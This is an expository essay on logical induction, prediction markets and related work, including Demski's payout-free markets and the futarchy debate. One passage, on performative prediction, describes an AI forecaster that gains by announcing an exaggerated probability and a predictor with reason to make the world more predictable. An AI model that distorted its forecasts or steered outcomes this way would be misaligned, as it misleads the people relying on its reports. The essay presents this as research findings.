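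Calibration is also easy to fake. If too few of a forecaster's 80 percent predictions come true, she can improve her record by assigning 80 percent to some things she knows are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, *unbiasedness*. Suppose an efficient rule, which may use the market's prices, selects infinitely many sentences from the list. The difference between their average price and the fraction that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. It converges to zero if a program can work out whether each selected sentence is true before the market has to price the next one. This condition fails for most of the sentences in the block example, because the market prices thousands of them before anyone learns the digit that decides them all. Prices are therefore easier to trust when the answers to earlier questions of the same kind are already known.

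### Sentences about the market's own prices

A logical inductor's prices come from a computer program, and arithmetic can describe computer programs, so some of the sentences in the market are about the market's own prices. For example, there might be a sentence for each day stating that the price of some other sentence that day is between 60 and 70 cents. The price of each day's sentence on that day approaches $1 when the other sentence's price is clearly inside the range and zero when it is clearly outside. The margin needed for "clearly" shrinks to nothing over time.

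A sentence can also be about its own price, such as "my price today is below 80 cents", with a new version each day. As with the 50-cent version that ruled out strategies with jumps, buyers profit whenever the price is below 80 cents, and sellers profit whenever it isn't. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents, getting so close that traders with continuous strategies can't act on which side of 80 it falls.

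"Logical Induction" compares this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks for your probability that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this same claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident that you will, you should lower your probability, and if you become confident that you won't, you should raise it. You end up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

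By the unbiasedness theorem, the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning close to 80 percent. So a price of 80 cents matches a frequency, but the market's own prices produce that frequency, because each sentence makes a claim about its own price. After the day is over, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and see whether the sentence was true.

### Trust in later prices

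Over time, a logical inductor's current price for a sentence approaches the average future price that its other prices imply. Similarly, an ordinary Bayesian who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Suppose a sentence costs 40 cents today, but the market's prices for sentences about its price next month imply an average of 60 cents. A trader could buy the sentence for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a claim that pays whatever the sentence costs next month. Next month it would sell the sentence for exactly what it owed on the claim and keep the 20-cent difference. If the market kept offering such prices, the trader could exploit it, so the gap must shrink toward zero.

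The *self-trust* theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is a conditional version of this. Roughly, it states that

E(φ is true, given that its later price is above p) ≥ p

where E is the market's expectation today and φ is a sentence. For example, given that the price will later exceed 95 cents, today's market puts the probability of φ at 95 percent or more, even if φ is cheap today.

Suppose, for example, that a share that pays $1 if φ's later price is above 95 cents costs 50 cents, and a share that pays $1 only if that happens and φ is true costs 30 cents. These prices imply a conditional probability of 60 percent. A trader buys one 30-cent share and sells 0.95 of a 50-cent share for 47.5 cents, which leaves it 17.5 cents ahead. If φ's later price is 95 cents or less, neither share pays, and the trader keeps the 17.5 cents. If the price is higher, the trader owes 95 cents but can sell a share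 of φ for more than that, so it ends up with more than 17.5 cents. The 30-cent share covers this sale because it pays $1 if φ is true.

This trader needs to sell φ at prices above 95 cents but not at 95 cents or below, which no continuous strategy can do exactly. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, in which the condition counts only partly when the later price is just above p. The gradual cutoff also avoids an absurd result when φ states that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If that price turns out to be 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the market shouldn't trust its later price. The probability of φ approaches zero given a later price of exactly 50 cents, but it is about 50 percent given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

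Trusting later prices is sensible when the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove a sentence, because the prices converge to the sentence's truth value. But the theorem also applies to sentences that the process never decides.

### How much one day's price guarantees

All these theorems are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, which generalizes the earlier example of a million mispriced days. An efficient trader can buy only a limited number of shares on any one day, so a finite number of bad days can't turn limited gains into unlimited ones. Suppose someone set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23. In Shafer's terms, the prices would still be unbeatable, even though they had jumped to zero and back without any relevant information.

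Early prices need not be consistent with one another. On day 17, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B alone costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second to get the probability of A given B would give 1,200 percent, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100 percent.

This limits what the prices can be used for. *Math for AI safety* suggests that a program could use them to judge whether another program will cooperate with it, before it has a proof either way. The theorems would eventually apply in a long series of encounters with programs that efficient traders can learn to predict, but they guarantee nothing about any single encounter, including the first.

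The published algorithm does somewhat better than the criterion requires because it limits each trader's gains. Suppose a trader buys provable sentences at 95 cents or less and waits for each proof before buying again. If it is first on the list, the $12 limit allows its $1 version at most 240 such purchases. If it is hundredth, the limit is about 10³² purchases. These limits apply only to the trader's purchases, and the market could misprice many more sentences while the trader waits for a proof.

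In general, nobody can calculate how long to wait before a price is reliable. Suppose a program could name, for any provable sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would always be above that level. We could then find out whether any given sentence was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price was too low for a provable sentence. If the sentence were provable, the first search would succeed. Otherwise, the sentence's price would approach a limit below $1, so the second search would succeed. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can name those days.

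### Traders outside the protected class

The guarantees apply only to traders that run in polynomial time, a limit that Garrabrant and colleagues chose partly because it is convenient for the proofs. They note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps on day n, would give a market that runs faster but learns less.

A trader with no time limit could easily exploit a logical inductor. It could compute distant digits of pi and, whenever a digit was a 7, buy a share in that claim for about 10 cents, making about 90 cents when the deductive process confirmed it. It could also compute the day's prices in advance and see whether the self-referential sentence would be priced above or below 80 cents. So a price of 10 cents represents the best that efficient traders can do, and a slower but more powerful reasoner would be right to disagree with it.

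*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a more general form of this problem. If a known program computes prices that change at every step, another program can run it one step ahead, buy before each rise, sell before each fall, and profit every time.

Conversely, for every trading program that always outputs an exact position, Svozil constructs a computable price sequence on which every position the program takes loses money. Suppose a trader plans to hold one share for the first period, bet on a fall in the second and then stop. If the price starts at $100, falls to $90 and then rises to $99, the trader loses $10 and then $9. Without restrictions, then, no trader wins against every price sequence, and every changing price sequence can be beaten by some trader. The outcome depends on which side can calculate what the other will do. In a logical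 inductor, MarketMaker receives the traders' combined strategy before it sets the day's prices, and the time limit prevents traders from running the whole market in advance.

Svozil's traders profit from changes in price, while shares in a logical inductor can also pay out. If the price of a single sentence converges, the remaining changes in that price may add up to only a small profit. Sentences about the digits of pi are a better opportunity for a powerful trader because there is a new one to exploit every day.

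### Sentences that are never proved or refuted

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, so a share in one never pays out and never becomes worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price still cannot approach zero, using a trader that has only $1. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would acquire an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. Because the sentence is never refuted, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1. The trader's possible gains would therefore be unlimited, and it would exploit the market even though no share ever paid out. A similar trader prevents the price from approaching $1.

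They call this property *non-dogmatism*. They also prove that the limiting price is at least

C × 2^(−κ)

where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence, and C is a constant for the whole market. A sentence that takes ten more bits to describe has a minimum about a thousand times lower. The limiting price is below $1 by at least the same amount, but the theorem doesn't determine where between these bounds it lies.

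One example concerns Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's day-n price for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1 forever. Given a list of inconsistent theories that can be generated efficiently, the market's prices for their inconsistency also approach $1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long, so it doesn't simply price every theory as consistent.

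These prices are compatible because the axioms allow for *non-standard* numbers, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some plausible worlds, one of these numbers encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does. The limiting price reflects every world that the axioms allow, including worlds that most mathematicians would say are wrong about the ordinary whole numbers. So it does not exactly measure how likely it is that arithmetic really is consistent.

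A better algorithm of the same kind would not fix this. We might want a reasoner to become certain of a general claim as it checks more and more cases and finds that they all hold. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit.

If someone later adopts an undecidable sentence B as an axiom, we can use its price to calculate new prices for other sentences. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B, which must be above zero, gives the price of A conditional on B. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. The price of B can then reasonably be read as the weight that the market gives to a possible new axiom. But this makes the price a judgement about possible extensions of the theory, and we cannot use any fact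 about numbers to show that it was too high or too low.

### Paying for a game instead of a proof

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on the choice of a formal theory and doesn't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They want the market to create that trust, because traders who use a good theory make money. They also object that the method is hard to extend beyond formal logic and ignores the structure of statements containing "for every" and "there is".

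The last criticism is partly right. Coherence does ensure that, in the limit, the price of "some number has this property" is at least as high as the price of "7 has this property". But in ordinary probability theory, the probability that some number has a property is also the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. A logical inductor's limiting prices can break this rule. For example, the price of "one of the first n numbers encodes a contradiction" goes to zero for every n, but the limiting price of "some number encodes a contradiction" is above zero.

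Their alternative is to change what a share pays for. Bets on some statements are easy to settle. A share in "Bob will die" can pay $1 when he dies, and a share in "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, to be returned if he dies. A bet on "some person is immortal" is harder to settle, because no single event would confirm or refute it.

Checking a growing range of cases and adjusting the payment each day fails for some statements. For example, "there is a largest whole number" is false, but every finite range of whole numbers has a largest member, so the share would always pay $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable method of adjusting payments can work for all statements with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

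One proposal settles bets through a *verification-falsification game*, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work. The holder of a share in a statement plays the Verifier, who tries to show that the statement is true, against a Falsifier. The Verifier chooses a finite set of candidates for each "there is" in the statement, and the Falsifier chooses a finite set of possible counterexamples for each "for every". These choices eventually leave a statement that a computer can check, and the Verifier wins $1 if it is true. The price of the share is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier.

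For the statement "for every number there is a larger prime", the Falsifier might choose 1,000, and the Verifier could answer with 1,009. A computer confirms that 1,009 is prime, so the share pays $1. For "there is a largest whole number", the Verifier goes first, and the Falsifier wins by adding one to the Verifier's number. The formal theory no longer determines who gets paid, but a trader can still use it to choose good moves.

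If a program can win the game for a statement against every opponent, a trader using that program could keep buying shares for less than $1 and collecting $1 on each. Prices that nobody can exploit must therefore approach $1. This gives a different answer about the consistency of arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the price of the statement that says so approaches $1, because the Falsifier can win only by producing an actual number that encodes a contradiction, and a non-standard number doesn't count.

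However, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders in this market no longer have an incentive to move the price to their own probability that the statement is true. They connect their proposal to *constructivism*, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists means being able to produce it. A trader might be sure that a number with some property exists and still refuse to pay more than a few cents for the share, because she doesn't know how to find such a number. So a low price could mean either that no such number exists or that nobody in the market knows how to find one.

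## A market with no fixed logic and no outside payout

In the markets described so far, something other than trading decides what a share is worth, such as an event, a proof released by the deductive process, or a player's win in a game. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a market that needs none of these. Its goods don't have to be statements, and traders make money only when prices change. He wanted to know which rules of logic and probability would still apply in such a market.

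### Evidence without certainty

In textbook Bayesian theory, people learn by becoming certain of something. Someone looks at a cloth, becomes certain that it is red, and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, describes how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey opposed this picture. Someone who glimpses the cloth in poor light may end up 60 percent sure that it is red without becoming certain of anything that would explain the 60 percent. Jeffrey called his alternative *radical probabilism*.

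He proposed a rule for such cases. If a glimpse changes the probability of A to c and tells the person nothing else, her new probability for any other statement B is

c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A)

Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cloth is her sister's if it is red, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. After the glimpse, her probability that it is her sister's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 percent. Jeffrey saw this as one reasonable way to learn among others. He also let people change their minds without observing anything new, as a reasoner does when it spends longer working on a digit of pi.

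Jeffrey's rule specifies the final probability of A, so the result of two observations can depend on their order. To avoid this, Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to record how strongly each piece of evidence favours A. In Demski's example, a person gives odds of 3 to 1 that humans, not aliens, made an ancient artefact. A metallurgist's tests favour humans by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two findings are independent, the odds become 6 to 1 in either order.

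Both kinds of evidence correspond to trades with Hanson's market maker. Buying a fixed number of shares from it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. When b is $5, the metallurgist's report has the same effect as buying 6.9 shares, and the anthropologist's has the same effect as selling 3.5. Together they move the price from 75 to 86 cents. Jeffrey's rule is more like trading until the price reaches a chosen level.

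### Apples, oranges and the moment of truth

Skyrms asked what consistency over time requires if we assume as little as possible about how people learn. He began with goods that have no truth value. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, spend $1 of the proceeds on an apple and keep $2. Tomorrow the apple will be worth at least as much as the orange the trader owes.

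In general, a trader has no such opportunity exactly when today's prices are a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights. If one of the goods is cash that keeps its value, a share that will cost either 30 or 60 cents tomorrow must cost between 30 and 60 cents today. The argument so far does not involve truth or probability.

To derive the usual laws of probability, Skyrms had to add a "moment of truth", a day when everyone learns which statements are true and every share becomes worth $1 or nothing. If A and B can't both be true, a share in "A or B" will be worth the same that day as a share in A plus a share in B, so it must also be worth the same as those two shares today. But someone who doubts that every statement will eventually turn out true or false has no reason to accept this step. Skyrms's example is an *intuitionist*, who holds that a mathematical statement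 is true only if someone can construct a proof of it.

Bets on tomorrow's prices avoid the problem because everyone will know those prices tomorrow. Skyrms concludes that these bets must obey the laws of probability even if bets on the original statements need not. A person's probabilities about her own later probabilities may therefore be better justified than her probabilities about the world.

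### Trading without payouts

Demski's market keeps Skyrms's unrestricted goods and adds traders. Every good has a price between zero and $1. New goods and new traders arrive each day, and the new traders bring less and less money, so the total money in the market never exceeds $1. Traders can follow any rule, however foolish, and can change it from day to day.

As in logical induction, a market maker sees everyone's strategy for the day, then sets prices at which it can't lose money. Demski relaxes the rules by letting a trader's orders change suddenly with price. A trader may, for example, buy a good below 3 cents and sell it above 3 cents, as long as it accepts any amount between the two orders at exactly 3 cents. Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, shows that suitable prices still exist. Manski's risk-neutral traders could therefore take part without smoothing their demand.

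A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its goods at today's prices. Trading doesn't change net worth, because goods trade at that day's prices, but it changes overnight when prices change. A trader who sells a good short, meaning without owning it, must hold $1 in cash for each share owed, in case the price rises to $1.

Demski gives an example with one good and two traders. Alice wants to spend 70 cents on the good, and Bob wants to use 30 cents to short it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents, so Alice buys one share. Bob sells one share short and receives 70 cents, which brings his cash to $1, exactly the collateral he needs. At 60 cents, Alice would have wanted 1.17 shares and Bob would have sold only 0.75, so the market maker would have had to cover the difference.

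If the price falls to 50 cents the next day, Alice has lost 20 cents and Bob has gained 20. If it rises to $1, Alice has all the money. The opening price is Alice's share of the money, as in Manski's model. The example doesn't specify what she or Bob believes about the good, or whether there is anything to believe about it.

### Evidence as a wealthy trader

A market like this could still have an official who announces that a good is worth $1 from now on. Demski points out that a trader with unlimited money could do the same job. To settle a good as true, this trader offers to buy any number of shares at $1. Alice can sell her share for $1, and Bob has to pay $1 for the share he owes. To settle the good as false, the trader offers to sell any number of shares at any price above zero.

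On this view, the deductive process in logical induction is a trader like any other, except that it has unlimited money and buys proved sentences. Other traders can play the same role more weakly. One might hold a price at 60 cents instead of $1, like the person who glimpsed the cloth. Another might push a price towards $1 with only a little money, so that others can outbid it. If a third trader had joined Alice and Bob at the start, she would have needed $2 to raise the price to 90 cents and $29 to raise it to 99 cents, and no finite sum would have raised it to $1.

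Demski concludes that evidence and prediction differ in degree, and he calls both *judgements*. Buyers range from *collectors*, who value a good for itself and don't care about profit, to *investors*, who buy only what they expect to sell for more. He puts the deductive process at the collectors' end. A trader that buys sentences because they are simple is close to that end too, although it also profits if simple sentences tend to turn out true.

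The deductive process has unlimited money but doesn't ruin the market for other traders, because it never changes a price once it has set it. It buys Alice's share for $1 and sells Bob one for $1, so it only passes Bob's money to Alice. Suppose instead that an unlimited trader held a price at 30 cents on odd days and 60 cents on even days. Anyone who noticed could double their money every two days at that trader's expense, and the richest traders would soon be those who had learned the pattern.

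Two traders with unlimited money can also conflict. Suppose one buys a sentence without limit whenever its price is below 5 cents, because the sentence is simple, and the other sells refuted sentences without limit whenever their price is above zero. If the deductive process refutes the simple sentence, no price balances their orders. Demski suspects that unlimited money is safe for any trader that can't be exploited in some suitable sense, but he hasn't defined that sense. It can't be the one used in logical induction, which rules out fixing every price forever.

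### Whether the rules assume the logic

Demski's other reason for removing the payouts is that logical induction doesn't independently support the laws of probability, or the classical logic behind them, even though its prices come to obey those laws. Plausible worlds treat "not", "and" and "or" classically by definition, so the traders' profits already depend on classical logic.

The assumption is easier to see in the early draft of the algorithm, which had special rules for arbitrage. If a sentence cost 50 cents and its negation 45, a trader could buy a fifth of a share in each for a total of 19 cents and exchange them with the market maker for 20. Trades like this force the two prices to add up to $1. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* raises a similar objection to the published version, in which a share in a sentence and a share in its negation are together worth $1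 even if the axioms can never settle the sentence.

The two halves of the usual Dutch book argument need different assumptions. If at most one of the shares in a statement and its negation can pay, their prices shouldn't add up to more than $1, because otherwise a trader could sell both and keep the difference. But buying both for 95 cents is a sure profit only if one of them is certain to pay, and for an intuitionist that may not be certain.

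Because of this objection, nobody can use the theorems about logical inductors to persuade an intuitionist. The objection doesn't count against the theorems themselves, or against using a logical inductor to price statements of ordinary arithmetic, where most people accept classical logic.

Sam Eisenstat has worked out an intuitionistic version of logical induction. Demski describes it only briefly, and Eisenstat had shared it only privately. In this version, the prices of a sentence and its negation no longer have to add up to $1 and can total less. If traders knew that nobody could ever prove or refute the sentence, both prices could be zero. A low price could therefore mean either that the sentence is probably false or that it will probably never be settled.

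Eisenstat's version recovers classical probabilities if we assume every sentence is either true or false. Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents, its negation costs 20, and a share in "one or the other" costs 50. Dividing the first two prices by 0.50 gives conditional prices of 60 and 40 cents, which add up to $1.

### The logic of safe exchanges

Demski then tried to let the market determine the logic. He started from exchanges that are safe at any prices. For example, someone who owns a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy with a cloudy morning can safely exchange it for one that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy, because the second ticket pays whenever the first does. In his system, A implies B if anyone who owns A could exchange it for B without risk of loss. One dollar in cash represents "true", since no good is ever worth more than $1, and a worthless contract represents "false".

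He defines the other logical operations as contracts whose payoffs depend on the prices of other goods. The values below are for a price of 60 cents for A and 70 cents for B.

| Contract | What it pays | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | $1 minus the price of A | 40 cents |
| Weak "A or B" | Whichever is worth more | 70 cents |
| Weak "A and B" | Whichever is worth less | 60 cents |
| Strong "A or B" | A plus B, up to $1 | $1 |
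| Strong "A and B" | A plus B minus $1, or zero if that is negative | 30 cents |

"Not not A" is worth exactly as much as A here. An intuitionist would not accept that in general, so this logic differs from Eisenstat's. It also has two versions of the classical law that every statement is true or false. The strong version of "A or not A" is always worth $1, but the weak version is worth only 60 cents in this case and can be worth as little as 50 cents. If every price is zero or $1, the two versions agree and classical logic holds, so here too the classical laws depend on something like Skyrms's moment of truth.

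The formulas match a system that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised, in which statements can be partly true. *Infinitesimally False* suggests reading such values as degrees of vagueness. "That box is small" might have a value of 0.6 even for someone who has measured the box. "This sentence is not true" has a value of 0.5, because its value must equal 1 minus itself. That value doesn't express uncertainty, because no later discovery will settle whether the sentence is true.

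Demski tentatively accepts this reading and describes his result as a logic for informal ideas that nobody has yet made precise. A price of 60 cents then becomes ambiguous in a new way, since it could mean that a sentence is probably true or that it is a borderline case.

The formulas don't give the probabilities of combined statements either. For example, if two fair coins are still untossed, shares in "heads" are worth 50 cents each. The holder of a contract can redeem it at any time. Redeeming the weak "or" contract today yields a share worth 50 cents, but waiting until both coins have landed gives a 75 percent chance of $1. The weak "and" contract is better redeemed today, when it is also worth 50 cents, because waiting gives only a 25 percent chance of $1. The table therefore shows what a contract would pay today, which can differ from what a trader should be willing to pay for it.

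### Prices with nothing behind them

If a good is worth only what someone will pay for it tomorrow, its price can stay wherever it starts. Suppose every trader buys the good below yesterday's price and sells it above that price. A price that starts at 30 cents will stay at 30 cents, and one that starts at 70 cents will stay at 70 cents. Both histories satisfy Skyrms's condition. In both, traders predict tomorrow's price correctly and nobody gains or loses money, but the price is not a forecast of anything except future prices.

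Some of the guarantees of logical induction would still hold in such a market. A trader could profit from a price that kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60, because buying low and selling high doesn't require a payout. The calibration theorem would no longer hold, since it compares prices with how often sentences turn out to be true.

The protection for undecidable sentences would also disappear. The trader that buys another share each time the price halves has unlimited possible gains only if its shares are valued by what they would pay in plausible worlds. Valued at current prices, they are worth almost nothing, so the trader loses its money as the price falls towards zero.

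Demski replies that investors' profits ultimately come from collectors. A market of investors alone could settle at any price, but a collector who buys a sentence when a proof appears gives investors something to predict. This seems right, and it means that a market without an official payout still needs a substitute for one, some trader who responds to the subject the price is supposed to be about.

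### Whose money counts as evidence

A trader can be rich without being responsive to the facts. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cyd have traded by Kelly's rule at 51 cents. A fourth trader, Dot, then arrives with unlimited money and holds the price at 95 cents. Ada's $20 becomes $35.49, Ben's $40 becomes $53.38, and Cyd is left with $11.12. Ben profits even though he thinks 95 cents is far too high. If the three later trade on a similar event without Dot, their price will be 72 cents.

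All of this happens whether Dot has seen the answer or just likes owning the shares. So evidence and prediction may differ only in degree in their effects on the price. But whether a trader is a good source of evidence depends on how it decides what to buy, and its wealth doesn't show that. An observer has to look at the trader itself, for example by checking that its program verifies proofs.

Demski accepts that the choice comes from outside the market. He writes that we treat the deductive process as the truth because we already trust it. He doesn't expect an objective test for telling collectors from investors, and thinks classifying a trader is itself a judgement. In a related proposal for training AI systems, a human trainer could add any trader to the system's market. She could overrule a trader she distrusted by adding another that took the opposite side of all its trades.

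*Augur* (2015), the design of a real prediction market, lets owners of a token called Reputation decide each market's outcome. They stake tokens on what they say happened, and others can dispute the result with increasingly large stakes. The design is meant to make honest reporting the most profitable choice. But if the stakes in a dispute grow large enough, the token splits into a separate version for each possible outcome, and staking more money no longer produces a single official answer.

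Jeffrey's view faces a more general form of the same difficulty. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006) lists, among the view's main challenges, that it seems inconsistent to treat probabilities as subjective while ranking some people's judgements above others', and argues that this challenge can be met. Demski answers that a radical probabilist doesn't have to trust whatever she will believe tomorrow. She can trust the conclusions she would reach by careful thought and distrust those a drug would give her. She still tells them apart by her own standard, and another consistent person may have a different one.

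One reader objected that this leaves philosophy with no foundation except the intuitions people start with. Mathematicians can settle disagreements with proofs, but people who start with different intuitions about ethics might reach different conclusions and have no way to resolve them. In Demski's scheme, an intuition is like a trader with limited money, who influences the price but can be outbid by stronger evidence or other intuitions. This explains how people can revise their intuitions, but not how much money each intuition should start with.

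The disagreement can persist even between two logical inductors. Demski says they will eventually trust each other on questions where both get plenty of feedback, a result he attributes to an unpublished theorem. But he sees no reason for one to defer to the other on sentences the axioms never settle, even if the other has been running much longer.

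## A market inside an agent whose predictions affect the world

Betting on a digit of pi doesn't change it. The same is true of nearly everything the traders have bet on so far, except sentences about the market's own prices. But if an agent uses prices to choose its actions, or people read the prices and act on them, a bet can change the event it is about.

### Prices that make themselves true

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a machine whose only purpose is to predict accurately. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. A forecast that stocks will fall would be just as accurate.

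The same thing can happen in a small market. Suppose that each week traders can buy shares that pay $1 if a bank suffers a run, with a different bank each week. Depositors watch the price. If it is below 50 cents, most leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it is 50 cents or more, many rush to withdraw, and the chance is 90 percent.

| Price | Chance of a run | Average profit from buying a share |
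|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10% | None |
| 30 cents | 10% | −20 cents |
| 70 cents | 90% | 20 cents |
| 90 cents | 90% | None |

At 30 cents, selling is profitable, and sales push the price down towards 10. At 70 cents, purchases push it up towards 90. A market that priced every bank at 10 cents would be well calibrated, and so would one that priced every bank at 90. A trader too small to move the price could not exploit either market, but bank runs would be nine times as common in the second.

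A trader rich enough to move the price can profit by changing which outcome is likely. Suppose the market uses Hanson's automated market maker with b at $5, and the price is 10 cents. A trader who buys until the price reaches 90 cents pays about $11 for 22 shares, which are then worth $19.80 on average because the outcome now has a 90% chance. In a logical inductor, a trader couldn't keep profiting this way for long, because MarketMaker limits the traders' combined gains in every world, including worlds that its own prices help to bring about. But that limit doesn't determine whether the price is 10 cents or 90 cents.

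Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother version of the bank example. If a newspaper's AI system announces probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An announcement p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate once it has been made. Here the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent. In a market, 60 cents would be a tipping point. At any price slightly above it, a run is a little more likely than the price implies, so traders buy and push the price up towards 90 cents. If the price is slightly below 60, they sell and push it down towards 10.

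A single forecaster has a different incentive. Suppose the AI system maximizes its expected logarithmic score, which rewards honesty most when forecasts don't affect events. In this example, it does best by announcing about 97 percent, which produces a 94 percent chance of a run and so exaggerates the risk. Its expected log loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.33 if it honestly announces 10 or 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best announcement is almost never a fixed point. They also show that prediction markets end at or near fixed points, because a trader with little influence over the price profits by correcting it. Competition among small traders therefore keeps the price accurate, but it doesn't favour the fixed point with fewer runs.

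In Demski's story, a single forecaster has a reason to make the world more predictable, while traders who can change events have a reason to upset confident forecasts. With b at $5, someone who can secretly make an event happen earns up to $15 if its price is 5 cents, but only 26 cents if its price is 95 cents. Such surprises in the story include an assassination, a boss ruining their own company, and streets flooded with jelly beans.

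*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* includes a poll, possibly fake, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. Shares in the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Another example is a 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases, which made itself false by helping to prompt the international response that prevented them. The collection also quotes a proof that a pollster can always find an election forecast that voters' reactions will confirm without changing the winner. There may be other forecasts that come true only because publishing them changes the winner.

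The traders inside an agent can affect the world only through market prices, which determine what the agent does.

### What a conditional price measures

Hanson proposed *decision markets* for choosing between two actions by predicting what each would lead to. Traders bet on the outcome separately for each action, the decision-maker picks the action with the better price, and the market refunds all bets on the other. He calls government by such markets *futarchy*. An agent could use a logical inductor's conditional prices in the same way.

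A market price conditional on an action estimates how likely an outcome is *given that* the agent takes the action, which can differ from the action's effect on the outcome. Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and can close its storm shutters, which make no difference to whether the glass breaks. The agent sees a weather report that the traders don't see.

| Weather | Days in 1,000 | Days with shutters closed | Chance that glass breaks |
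|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | 200 | 180 | 50% |
| Calm | 800 | 80 | 5% |

Glass breaks on 94 of the 260 days when the shutters are closed, so a share in "the glass breaks", conditional on closing them, costs 36 cents. It breaks on 46 of the 740 days when they are open, so the same share conditional on leaving them open costs 6 cents. The traders may know that the shutters are harmless, but anyone who bet on that basis would lose money. Even if closing the shutters halved the risk, the share would still cost 18 cents with them closed and 6 cents with them open.

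If the traders saw the weather report before betting, the two prices for harmless shutters would be equal, at 50 cents on stormy days and 5 cents on calm ones. But if the agent follows the misleading prices and never closes the shutters again, the market refunds every bet on closing them, so nobody can profit by correcting the 36-cent price.

### The 2025 debate over decision markets

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected to futarchy in 2015 on the grounds that decision markets reveal correlations and not causes. The objection attracted much more attention ten years later, when the blogger Dynomight made it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. One of the examples is a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Traders who think a replacement would do slightly better might still bet on a lower price, because the firing would suggest that the board's chair had turned against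 Musk and might then do other things that hurt the company.

Basing the decision on the prices doesn't solve the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59 percent chance that it is the heads coin. When trading ends, the market flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. If traders expect somebody to discover which kind of coin B is before trading ends, they will pay nearly $1 for a bet on it, because if B is the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

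A user of the prediction site Manifold ran this experiment, in which the truth about B came out a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price soon rose to about 90 percent.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this result but denies it is a serious objection. The bias arises only when someone learns something relevant after traders set prices and before the decision is made. In the Manifold experiment, the prices were right by the time the market closed. He recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing each decision shortly before making it, so that no new information can arrive in between.

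Dynomight had a second version for this reply. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that someone reveals the truth about B. If U is the price of B before either happens, a bet on B breaks even when

½(0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

The first term covers an immediate close, when the market flips B. The second covers a revelation, after which the bet stands only if B is the heads coin. Solving for B's price gives 74 cents, so a market that closed without warning would select the worse coin. Even if B had only a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin, its price would be 62 cents and the market would still select it. Hanson proposes holding a new decision market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. Bets on B then stand only if the market flips it immediately, and its price falls to 59 cents.

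This kind of bidding also has a limit. A trader whose own purchase would tip the decision towards B can't assume that someone else has learned that B is good, so near the point of decision that trader should pay only what the coin seems to be worth.

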